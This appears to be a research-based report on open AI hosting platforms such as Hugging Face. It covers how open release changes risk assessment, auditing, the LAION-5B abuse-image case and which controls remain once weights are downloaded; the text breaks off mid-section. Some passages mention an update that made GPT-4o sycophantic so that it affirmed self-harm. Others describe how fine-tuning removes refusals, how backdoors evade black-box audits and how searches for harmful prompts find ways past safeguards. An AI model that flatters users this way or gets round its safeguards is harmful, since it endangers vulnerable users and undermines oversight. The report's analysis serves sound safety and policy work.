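# Open AI platforms and risk assessment: how hosting models and datasets openly changes who can assess and reduce risks

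## What is an open AI platform, and what does it mean to characterise a risk?

An open AI platform is a website where anyone can publish and download AI models and datasets. The best known is Hugging Face, which three French entrepreneurs founded in New York in 2016, according to DW. Alibaba's ModelScope is a similar platform in China.

An AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until a program that reads them can produce useful text, images or speech. Anyone who has the file and a strong enough computer can run the model without help from the people who trained it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the files of their leading models on their own machines and sell access to the answers, while hosting platforms usually offer the file itself.

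Hugging Face stores each model and dataset in its own repository, a folder with a public web page and a history of changes. The front page of a model's repository is its model card, in which the publisher describes what the model is for, how it did in tests and where it fails. Some publishers leave the card nearly empty. The platform also hosts Spaces, small applications that let visitors try a model in the browser without downloading anything.

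The most recent figures for Hugging Face's size come from Nvidia, its future owner. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counted over 3 million models, a million applications and half a million datasets, and said more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site. But AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, had put the number of datasets at nearly a million two months earlier, in July 2026. These totals depend on whether they include empty, duplicate or restricted repositories, so they are best treated as orders of magnitude.

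### One model's passage through the platform

Suppose a laboratory has trained a language model with 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 16 gigabytes. The laboratory opens a repository and uploads the weights, some small files that software needs to load them, a licence and a model card. It can leave the repository open to everyone or choose gated access, which requires people to accept terms, give their details or wait for approval before downloading.

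A developer elsewhere downloads a complete copy of the model with a single command. People who download a model have to run it on their own computing infrastructure, on their premises or in the cloud, or they can pay Hugging Face to host it (Fortune, 2026). The developer then fine-tunes the model on a few thousand customer-service conversations. This further training changes the model's weights and therefore its behaviour, sometimes well beyond the subject of the new data.

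The developer uploads the result under a new name. This derivative has its own page, card and publisher, and its card should name the original as its base. A third person may compress the derivative until it fits on a laptop. A fourth may merge it with another derivative by averaging their weights. After a few such steps, someone is using a model that the original laboratory has never seen, and the test results in the laboratory's card are for an ancestor of that model. An assessor has to test the model in use to know how it behaves.

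### Who owns Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. That price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia’s $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang’s vision*). Investors had valued the company at $4.5 billion in 2023 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*).

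Nvidia's deal to buy Hugging Face has not closed, although some coverage reads as if it had. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*, for instance, also says that Nvidia "gains control" of the platform. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that the purchase was still waiting for regulators. The US Justice Department is one of the authorities looking into the deal. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relayed Reuters' report that officials want to know whether Nvidia would capture a basic distribution point for AI and could use it to hurt rivals.

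Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that the platform will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia hardware. He left his post on 12 November and returned on 1 December. While he was away, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, restated the company's commitment to open source (Le Monde Informatique, *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang*, 2026). Delangue has since said that the upheaval did not derail the plan.

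Most commentary on the pledge concerns competition. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) suggested that Nvidia might steer developers towards its own products, and noted that ownership would show Nvidia which models are trending and which datasets its customers download. For risk assessment, it matters more that Nvidia is, by Huang's account, already the largest contributor to the platform, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. If the sale goes through, Nvidia will also have the final say over what the platform restricts or removes. In his announcement, Huang expresses a general hope of improving safety and model evaluation on the site, but he makes no commitment on how Hugging Face would treat a complaint about one of Nvidia's own models.

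### Open weights and open source

People often call any downloadable model "open source". The looser usage hides a difference that matters to anyone trying to assess the model.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer may still withhold the training data, the training code and the record of how it chose the data. Open-source AI has to meet a stricter standard, usually the definition adopted in October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. As quoted in ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available*, it sets out four freedoms: anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes.

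People need certain materials to exercise those freedoms, so the definition also lists what a developer must release. InfoQ (2024) summarised the list as the parameters, the complete code for processing the data and training the model, and sufficiently detailed information about the data, including where it came from and how the developer selected and labelled it. Requiring the data itself was difficult because some of it is private or under copyright. A developer who trained on hospital records, for example, cannot lawfully publish them. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* therefore asks for all the training data that the developer can legally share.

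In open-source software, programmers edit the source code to change the program, and nobody would accept a description of the code instead. The Open Source Initiative argues that a description is enough for training data because, although the data matters for studying a model, practitioners do not necessarily go back to it when they modify one. The 8-billion-parameter model above supports this, since nobody who altered it needed the original data. But the argument is about modification, and a person who wants to know whether the data contained private medical details, or the answers to the tests in the model card, learns less from a description than from the data itself.

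Even so, many well-known "open" models do not comply. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network for organisations that manage open-source software, listed Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite among the non-compliant commercial systems.

OpenForum Europe, a think tank on open technology, defends the definition as a yes-or-no test, arguing that blurring the answer would disrupt the cycle of open innovation. Such a test works for labelling a release but is less useful to an assessor, who needs to know which components are missing. The Model Openness Framework, which researchers working with the Linux Foundation published in March 2024, instead grades releases by completeness. A release in its lowest class, "open model", includes the architecture, the final parameters and basic documentation such as a model card and test results. The next class, "open tooling", adds the code for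 training, running and testing the model. The top class, "open science", adds the training datasets, a research paper and intermediate versions of the weights. Each component must also carry a suitable open licence. An outsider can probe what a model does with a release in the lowest class, but needs more of the components to trace why the model does it or to repeat the developer's own tests exactly.

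### From fully closed to fully open

Both schemes describe what a developer publishes, but they don't cover the many ways of letting people use a model without publishing it. The standard reference for these is *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Irene Solaiman, then at Hugging Face, arranged the generative AI systems of 2018 to 2022 on a six-level scale.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example in Solaiman |
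|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2, four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | A channel through which other programs can query the model and sometimes fine-tune it | OpenAI's original GPT-3 |
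| Downloadable | The weights, without some of the other components | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

Solaiman's main claim about the scale is that moving towards the open end makes outside audits and community research easier but makes risk harder to control. A developer that hosts its model can watch for risky behaviour, limit the number of requests and withdraw access. But a person who has downloaded the weights can weaken or switch off safety controls such as content filters, and the developer has no good way of finding out.

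In Solaiman's scheme, gating is a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. It works best where the developer still holds the model. With a gated download, an approved user can pass the file to someone who never applied. Solaiman therefore calls gating downloads technically unreliable, though she still considers it a worthwhile barrier. A staged release can fail in a similar way. Stability AI first offered a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

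A fully open system cannot have gated access. Solaiman defines it that way, and the Open Source Initiative's four freedoms imply the same, because they let anyone use a system for any purpose without asking permission. The freedoms also rule out licences that forbid harmful uses. BLOOM is at the open end of Solaiman's scale, but its licence prohibits a list of uses, so it would fail the Open Source Initiative's test. Developers who publish everything but restrict who may use it, or for what, cannot call it "open source" by that definition.

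The scale is several years old and does not quite fit a hosting platform, because a single model on Hugging Face can be downloadable from its repository, usable in a Space and available through a paid hosting service at the same time. Someone may also have published an ungated copy of a gated model. A risk estimate should use the most open level at which people can get the model, even if its developer chose a more restricted one.

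### Characterising a risk

The vocabulary for such estimates comes from the regulation of toxic substances. In 1983 the US National Research Council, in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, divided the assessment of a chemical into four steps. In the first, hazard identification, analysts establish whether the substance can cause a given harm. In the second, they work out how the harm grows with the dose, and in the third, how many people are exposed to the substance, to how much of it and for how long. In the last, risk characterisation, they combine these findings to estimate how much harm to expect under stated conditions and how uncertain that estimate is.

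A later report from the same council, *Understanding Risk* (1996), objected that a technical summary written at the end often failed to answer the questions of the people affected. The report recommended involving them from the start, both in deciding which harms to study and in reading the results. This advice may be useful for AI, since a developer assessing its own model may not think of the harms that matter most to others.

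Carried over to AI, the terms look like this:

- The hazard is something the model can do that could hurt someone, such as imitating a real person's voice.
- Exposure is contact with that ability. Where the danger is deliberate misuse it has two sides: the people who can get a model that will do it, and the people they can reach with it.
- Likelihood is the chance that the contact ends in harm.
- Severity is how bad the harm is when it happens.
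- Uncertainty covers how far the assessor could be wrong about any of these.

The AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, defines risk by likelihood and the size of the consequences. Exposure is then part of likelihood rather than a separate term. This is simpler but inconvenient here, because openness changes exposure most.

An invented example shows by how much. A company has built a voice-cloning model and offers it through an API to 10,000 customers. Say that 0.2% of them attempt a fraud in a given month, that the company's checks stop nine attempts in ten, that half of the remaining attempts succeed, and that each success costs a victim $2,000. Then:

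10,000 × 0.002 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $2,000 a month

Now the company publishes the weights and 100,000 people download them. The checks ran on the company's servers, so they no longer apply:

100,000 × 0.002 × 1 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $200,000 a month

The expected loss is a hundred times larger, although the model imitates voices no better than before and each fraud costs its victim the same. A factor of ten comes from wider reach, and another factor of ten comes from the absence of the checks that had stopped most would-be fraudsters with accounts from using the ability. Solaiman also connects reach to risk, writing that more open systems are likely to reach more people and so have a higher chance of causing harm.

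The calculation gives the total loss, but some of these fraudsters would have used another voice cloner anyway, so the marginal risk, the part that the release itself adds, could be far smaller. The calculation also omits other factors that could change the risk. People who download weights may intend fraud more or less often than paying customers do, and a skilled user can fine-tune the model to imitate voices better. Researchers among the 100,000 might also use their copies to build a detector of cloned speech.

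Once the weights are released, outsiders can test the model themselves, so everyone may learn more about what it can do, but the company knows less about how people use it. Before the release, the company could count its API customers, see how many attempts its checks blocked and correct its estimates every month. Afterwards it has a download counter, which doesn't record the copies that people pass on or what anyone does with them.

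## Who can examine an openly hosted model or dataset, and how much examination gets done?

Anyone can examine a public model or dataset without permission, but how much they can learn depends on which parts the developer has published. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by what the auditor can access.

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability a language model assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor has the weights and can fine-tune the model or observe its internal signals as it runs. Outside-the-box access covers material such as the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results, which an open-weight release doesn't have to include.

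### What each level of access reveals

Querying a model through an interface is enough to find many harms that occur in ordinary use. For instance, if a recruitment chatbot ranked the same CV lower under a foreign name, a journalist or consumer group could show this with a few hundred paired queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that it has the advantage of showing how the system behaves in practice. Someone who tests downloaded weights learns nothing about the filters a company has put around its own hosted copy.

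Auditors who can query a model but not inspect its internals can try only the inputs they think of. Casper and colleagues note that these black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers, such as a particular phrase, that make a model misbehave. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

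An auditor with a model's weights can look for abilities the model doesn't normally show. A model may refuse to explain how to make a poison because its developer trained it to refuse, while the knowledge is still in the parameters. An auditor can fine-tune the model to remove the refusals and then test what it knows. This doesn't always require a download, because some companies offer fine-tuning of their closed models through an API. Other tests need deeper access, such as using the weights to calculate how each small change to a prompt would alter the answer, which allows a systematic search for prompts that produce harmful answers. Academics with computing budgets and specialist auditors gain most from having the weights. Companies that build on the model gain too, because they can test the exact version they will ship and no supplier can change it without telling them.

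Other risks come from the training data, which may include private details, copyrighted books or illegal images. A model's weights do not list its sources, so outsiders generally need the data itself to confirm that it included a particular item. Publishing the dataset therefore helps child-protection organisations, privacy regulators, artists and authors, few of whom could do much with the weights.

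Developers rarely publish a full training record, including their methods and settings, intermediate versions of the weights, and the results of their own tests. An investigator who has one can trace a fault to the decision that caused it, or discover that the developer knew about a problem and released the model anyway. Such a record is most useful to regulators after an accident and to scientists who want to repeat the work.

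A developer can give chosen auditors most of this without publishing anything. Casper and colleagues describe secure research rooms, legal agreements and interfaces through which an auditor can run any test on the weights but cannot copy them. Regulators and litigants can sometimes obtain training data by legal means. Open release differs in that nobody selects the examiners. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Release* that a list of experts chosen in advance may leave out people whose contributions no one foresaw.

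### What it costs to examine a large model

*Beyond Release* is mainly about the gap between making a component available and making it usable. Solaiman and colleagues divide access into three parts. Resourcing is the hardware and money a person needs to run the system, technical usability is the software and skill they need, and utility is whether the system does anything useful for them, for example in their language.

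Their figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025, show how much an auditor's resources matter. Compressed to one byte for each of its 405 billion parameters, the model needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 processors. These cost about $25,000 each at the time, so the processors alone come to $200,000. At the original precision and with the longest inputs the model accepts, it needs twelve, or $300,000. Fine-tuning all the parameters takes 3.25 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so by the same arithmetic an auditor who wants to search thoroughly for dormant abilities would need 41 of them, costing about $1 million.

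Renting machines by the hour is much cheaper than buying them, and auditors can use fine-tuning methods that train only a small set of added parameters. They can also save money by testing a compressed version of a model, or a smaller model trained to imitate it. DeepSeek released imitations of its reasoning model small enough to run on a personal computer. But a finding about a compressed or imitation model may not hold for the original, and most of the risk estimate concerns the original.

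The cheapest way to study a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B is to pay a hosting company perhaps a few dollars per million words. This gives the researcher only black-box access. Although anyone can in principle inspect the model's parameters, many of the people studying it see no more of it than they would of a closed model.

Skill narrows the group further, because an assessor has to set up the software, know which attacks have worked before and interpret the results. Free libraries and courses help, but Solaiman and colleagues point out that malicious users can have them too. Cost and difficulty also hold back abusers, though probably less than assessors. A fraudster needs the model to do only one thing and can use an interface somebody else built, whereas an assessor has to check many things the model might do. Small models are easier to examine. The 8-billion-parameter model described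 earlier fits on a single processor, so a university group or a determined amateur can examine it at every level its publisher allows.

### The case that openness makes AI safer

The fullest recent statement of this case is *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025). It is the proceedings of the "Columbia Convening", a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024 with more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. The paper concludes that openness "can enhance safety by enabling independent scrutiny, decentralised mitigation, and culturally plural oversight".

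The argument for open access is that it allows independent scrutiny. François and colleagues cite Gemma Scope, a set of tools that Google DeepMind published for tracing which internal features of its open-weight Gemma models are active when they answer. Even partial openness helps, they say. For example, some standard measures of how well a safety filter separates harmful from harmless text require the probability scores behind each decision, which several commercial services do not provide.

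Decentralised mitigation means that the people who deploy a model can build and adjust its protections themselves. This follows from a view found throughout the proceedings that safety depends on the whole system at least as much as on the model. A model that is harmless in a spelling checker may be dangerous in a medical transcription tool, where it can invent treatments, and the hospital using the tool is better placed than the model's original developer to notice. Plural oversight applies the same reasoning to culture and language. A laboratory in California is unlikely to know which insults are dangerous in Amharic, but open tools let people who do know write their own filters.

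The proceedings also include an argument from computer security. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has written that, by general consensus in its field, publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who will often get the tools anyway.

François and colleagues found few safety tests for languages other than English or for models that handle images and sound, weak defences against attacks on AI agents, and too few ways for the communities most affected by AI to take part. They also report that developers who use open models have to assemble their own protections from tools that often duplicate each other and don't work together, while most closed models come with filters already in place. Many of the contributors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. That is no reason to dismiss their argument, but it is almost entirely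 about what openness permits. How often people examine open models and datasets, and what happens when they find something, are factual questions.

Open-source programmers have a saying that, given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. The best-documented test of that idea in AI concerns a dataset.

### How outsiders found child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B as a list of about 5.85 billion images on the public web. Each entry gives an image's address, its caption and a few computed scores, including an estimate of whether the image is "not safe for work", but not the image itself. To train an image generator, developers run a program that downloads the images from these addresses. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on images from parts of the list.

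404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) reports that LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat in 2021 that they had tried to remove illegal images but could not guarantee success. In August 2022, a user reported an entry on Hugging Face whose caption suggested paedophilia. Seven months later, an engineer who had worked on the dataset answered that the link was dead and that he had removed it anyway. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, then found an entry whose Spanish caption appeared to describe child exploitation. When he raised the alarm publicly, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist replied that people had spent a lot of time looking for such material and had found none.

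Champandard's tip reached David Thiel, the chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online platforms. Thiel began work in September 2023. US law forbids researchers to search for or view such images, so he needed a method that never showed him one. He described it in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

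1. He picked the entries that LAION's own software had scored as most likely to be unsafe and sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
2. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally look at the images, and they confirmed or rejected each one.
3. The dataset came with a mathematical summary of what each image shows. Thiel searched for entries whose summaries were close to those of the confirmed images, which gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
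4. He ran the images that PhotoDNA did not recognise through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and sent its strongest hits to the Canadian centre as well. He also compared fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

On 20 December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he had found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material. Outside bodies had validated 1,008 of them.

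That is about one validated image in every 5.8 million entries. A person looking at one random entry per second, nonstop, would need 67 days on average to find one, and the search would be illegal. Thiel could not have checked the whole list by machine either, because PhotoDNA accepted about five queries a second by default, and 5.85 billion entries would take 37 years at that rate. He succeeded because he had a list of known images to compare against, partners with legal authority to look, and LAION's own scores, which he used to decide where to start. Of these, the thousands of developers who had handled the dataset had only the scores.

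Thiel told Hendrix that he could do the analysis only because LAION had been transparent about its data, and that he suspected other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. He also thought the discovery should not have been necessary. LAION had filtered the images with keywords and its own software, but he said it could have removed every image already known to a child-safety organisation by consulting that organisation while building the dataset.

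#### What LAION withdrew and reissued

LAION took down LAION-5B and an older dataset, LAION-400M, on 19 December 2023, 16 months after the first report on Hugging Face. LAION (2024) later complained that it had heard about the study from a journalist only a day before publication, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. The objection is fair, because security researchers normally warn the owner of a faulty system first, so that it can be fixed before attackers learn of the fault. But people outside Stanford had already tried to warn LAION directly. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) noted that developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April.

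If LAION had deleted only the bad entries from the dataset, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions and obtained a directory of child abuse images. LAION therefore deleted far more. The new version, Re-LAION-5B, was released on 30 August 2024 without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations, and without tens of millions of other entries that had high unsafe scores and suspicious captions. Anyone who compares the versions now finds the illegal links mixed in with all the other deleted entries. LAION also put the new version behind gated access and asks researchers for their affiliation.

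LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound and says it refutes claims that there were many thousands. The figure is an upper bound only on images that LAION's partners already knew about in July 2024. LAION also relied mainly on exact fingerprints, which Thiel told Hendrix fail if anything in the image has changed, so they would have missed a resized copy. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found, partly because about 30% of the addresses he checked no longer worked. Both estimates are uncertain. Many of LAION's matches were probably dead links too, so its count may overstate the number of images that people could still reach in 2024 and understate the number that developers had downloaded earlier.

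Another outside group, Human Rights Watch (2024), identified personal photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the same data. LAION's crawl had picked up the photos without the families' knowledge. None of the photos was illegal. LAION doubted that all the links Human Rights Watch sent led to private information, but removed them as a precaution.

#### Why the old copies remained

LAION could delete its own files but not the copies other people had downloaded. It urged everyone with a copy to delete it or clean it by removing any entries not on the new list, but no one can check how many did. 404 Media reported that many copies were also circulating publicly at the time of the takedown, including on Hugging Face.

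The models trained on the dataset stayed available even longer. Thiel considered them the larger source of harm, and his report recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. An older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion stayed on Hugging Face for eight more months. The company Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, days after a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley had asked why it was still there (ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*). Runway said the removal was planned. By then, people had built thousands of other models on Stable Diffusion 1.5, by Thiel's estimate.

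The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025 and that most came from Amazon, which had scanned its closed training data for known abuse images. The company says it removed the material before training, and that its scan was deliberately over-inclusive, so many of the reports were false alarms. Amazon therefore did what LAION had failed to do, without any outside scrutiny. But its reports contained almost nothing about where the images had come from, and NCMEC said it could do nothing with them. Amazon said it did not have those details. In LAION-5B, by contrast, every entry was a web address that an investigator could follow to the site hosting the image.

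The affair may also have discouraged developers from being open. Thiel observed that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had better safeguards but that its makers disclosed less about how they trained them. Critics can find faults in the training data a company publishes, so a competitor with worse data can avoid embarrassment by disclosing nothing.

### How much examination gets done

LAION-5B was one of the most prominent datasets in the field, and most uploads to Hugging Face get far less attention. Nobody has counted how many of the platform's models an outsider has tested. It is easier to count how many publishers say in the model card that they have looked for risks themselves, and researchers have done that.

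Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2024) ran the largest such study, *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems*. They started with the 700,072 models on Hugging Face on 15 June 2024, left out gated ones, and kept 456,545 that appeared ready for use. They then used a program to check whether each model card had sections on evaluation and on risks, biases and limitations. Of these models, 15.9% reported some evaluation and 2.2% described any risks. The second figure sensibly excludes risk sections that contained only "More information needed", a placeholder some software inserts when it creates a card automatically. A risk heading appeared in 21.6% of the models, so roughly nine in ten of those headings had nothing of substance under them.

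The researchers next asked whether developers who test their models are also more likely to document risks. They included only the 7,092 models whose size and training data they could establish. (The figure in the abstract is 7,903, which looks like a typo.) Developers documented risks for 7.9% of these models. The odds of risk documentation were 149% higher for models with a reported evaluation, after controlling for size, popularity, type of developer and other factors. For example, if a model without a reported evaluation had a 5% chance of having its risks documented, a similar model with one would have a chance of about 12%.

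The result for competitive models was the opposite. Hugging Face ran a public leaderboard that ranked language models by their average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, and it included 789 of the models in the sample. Among these, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 53% lower odds of documenting risks. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that competition for rank draws attention away from safety. That is plausible, but only about 69 of the 789 model cards (8.7%) documented any risks, and a correlation based on so few cannot show that the leaderboard was the cause.

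The study has other limits, and *Responsible AI in the OSS*, the version Chakraborti and colleagues presented at a conference in 2025, acknowledges some of them. The researchers did not judge whether any risk section was adequate, so a single vague sentence counts as much as a thorough analysis. The statistical analysis covers under 2% of the usable models. Those models are unusually transparent because their developers had published the training data, so typical models probably do worse.

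Later studies also find that documentation is thin, but their figures are higher or lower depending on what they count. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) extracted machine-readable lists of components from about 98,000 models. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) and *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) summarise earlier counts for models and datasets.

| Sample | What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
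|---|---|---|---|
| 456,545 usable models | A heading for risks in the card | 21.6% | Chakraborti and colleagues |
| The same models | Actual text about risks | 2.2% | Chakraborti and colleagues |
| 159,000 models | Information about bias | 18% | *When Models Meet Users* |
| About 98,000 models | An entry for safety risk assessment | 9.8% | *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* |
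| 11,682 popular dataset cards | A section on bias and limitations | 6.8% | *Studying AI Act Mentions* |

Placeholder text may explain much of the spread, since counting headings gives about ten times the figure for real content. The bill-of-materials data list no intended use for any of the 98,000 models, which is hard to believe because the platform's standard template includes it. The software probably missed some information that a human reader would have found.

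All these studies measure what publishers disclose, and outside examination may leave no trace in a model card. An academic who finds a bias publishes a paper, and AI Forensics published its own report on its audit of the platform. Hugging Face has proposed a system for sharing test results, which would make such work easier to find. For now, Chakraborti and colleagues' figures on collaboration give the best hint of how many people look closely at a typical model. Individuals uploaded roughly 87% of the usable models, and a similar share had never received a pull request (a change proposed by another user). People can test a model without proposing changes, but a project that has never had an outside contribution has probably had few outside inspectors.

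The averages make the situation look worse than it is for most users, because use and documentation are concentrated on the same few models. Only about 5% of the usable models powered a Space. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites research in which the 1,000 most downloaded models had better cards than the 1,000 least downloaded. *Studying AI Act Mentions* reports a wider gap for datasets, with documentation for 86% of the 100 most downloaded and 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded.

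Popularity did not prevent problems with LAION-5B, and even popular developers often do not report tests that matter for an open release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) compared the safety reporting for ten models from the most downloaded open developers of 2025. For six of the models, the developer described how it had selected or cleaned the training data, in some cases in one to three sentences. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of what the model could do after an adversary had altered it.

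The claim that many eyes will catch problems is weakest for derivatives. Inspectors mostly examine the original model, while a user may be running a version that someone fine-tuned last week and described in two lines. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "Safety Card" on which the publisher of a derivative would report whether anyone had repeated the safety tests after the change, how the results compared with those of the base model, and how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. These are the right things to report, but the publisher is usually an individual working alone, and such publishers already leave most of the risk sections in existing model cards empty.

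## What stays under anyone's control after a model has been downloaded?

Once people can download a model, its developer has little control over what they turn it into, and much less than if it served the model from its own machines. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) examined which of the usual controls stop working after an open release. Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, developed the framework jointly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* covers much of the same ground.

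| Control | While the developer serves the model | After people have copied the files |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The developer can ask who customers are before letting them in | A gated download checks only the first recipient |
| Monitoring | The developer can search requests for signs of abuse | The developer sees nothing of what a copy does |
| Account bans | The developer can cut off an abuser | There is no account to close |
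| Filters | Separate programs screen requests and answers | Users can switch them off |
| Labels on output | The developer can mark everything the model generates | Users can run the model without the marking |
| Updates | One change on the server reaches every user | A new version reaches those who install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | The developer can delete its own page but not the copies |

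A developer that runs a model on its own servers and learns of a way past the model's safeguards can look for the attack in the logs, block it and ban the people behind it. These controls are far from perfect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting of AI safety scientists, cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 systems in commercial use.

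Filters are still somewhat useful after an open release. Tse and colleagues point out that they prevent accidents, deter unskilled abusers and give companies that build on the model a starting point for their own protections. A school that installs a tutoring model has no reason to turn off its filter, but a fraudster does. A filter published with the weights should therefore lower the estimated risk of accidents a lot, but that of deliberate misuse very little.

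Developers can also partly make up for the loss of monitoring by studying how people abuse similar models on commercial services and by inspecting publicly posted derivatives. These methods don't cover copies that people run privately.

### Why a release is irreversible

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it so sycophantic that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version, but the existing copies would not have changed.

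A repair is even harder to spread through derivatives. Suppose the laboratory with the 8-billion-parameter model finds a fault and publishes corrected weights. The developer of the customer-service version would have to hear about the correction, download the new weights, repeat the fine-tuning and test the result. Whoever compressed that version for laptops would then have to compress it again. Some will decide not to update a product that already works. Companies like open weights partly because no supplier can change the model they are using, but this also means they can keep a faulty version indefinitely.

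A developer cannot take back a model's weights once others have downloaded them, so there is some value in waiting to publish them. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through an API, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This approach reduces risk only if the company is prepared to withhold the weights when the early stages go badly.

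Hosting companies can still limit access to the largest models after release. Few people can afford the $200,000 of processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, so most use a copy on a hosting company's machines. If the hosts stopped serving such a model, far fewer people could use it, although a well-funded group with the files could still run it.

Engineers are also looking for ways to share a model while keeping some control over it. A developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own server, tie the files to particular secure hardware, or publish the weights in encrypted form and keep the key needed to prepare inputs for them. None of these is an open-weight release, because users cannot run the whole model independently, but they could be steps toward one. These methods are not ready for large models. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion of a small model, and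 nobody knows how much harder this gets with size. The encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, at best around a hundredth of the size of the laboratory's model.

### Why refusals wear off

Tse and colleagues write that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. They use the term for further training in which a developer teaches a finished model to decline harmful requests. This training changes the model's weights, so every copy has it.

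Safety training doesn't change a model very deeply. A model that has learned to refuse still has the knowledge in its parameters, so further training can bring back the old behaviour without teaching it anything new. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can be enough. Only one person needs the skill to do this, because everyone else can download the result. People have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

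*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals, though less than deliberate alteration does. The developer of the customer-service model may therefore have made it more willing to give dangerous advice even though the new data contained no dangerous sentences, and the original laboratory's refusal tests would not reveal this.

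### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If safety training only hides knowledge, a developer might do better to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models from scratch with and without text about biology relevant to weapons. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, and the UK AI Security Institute.

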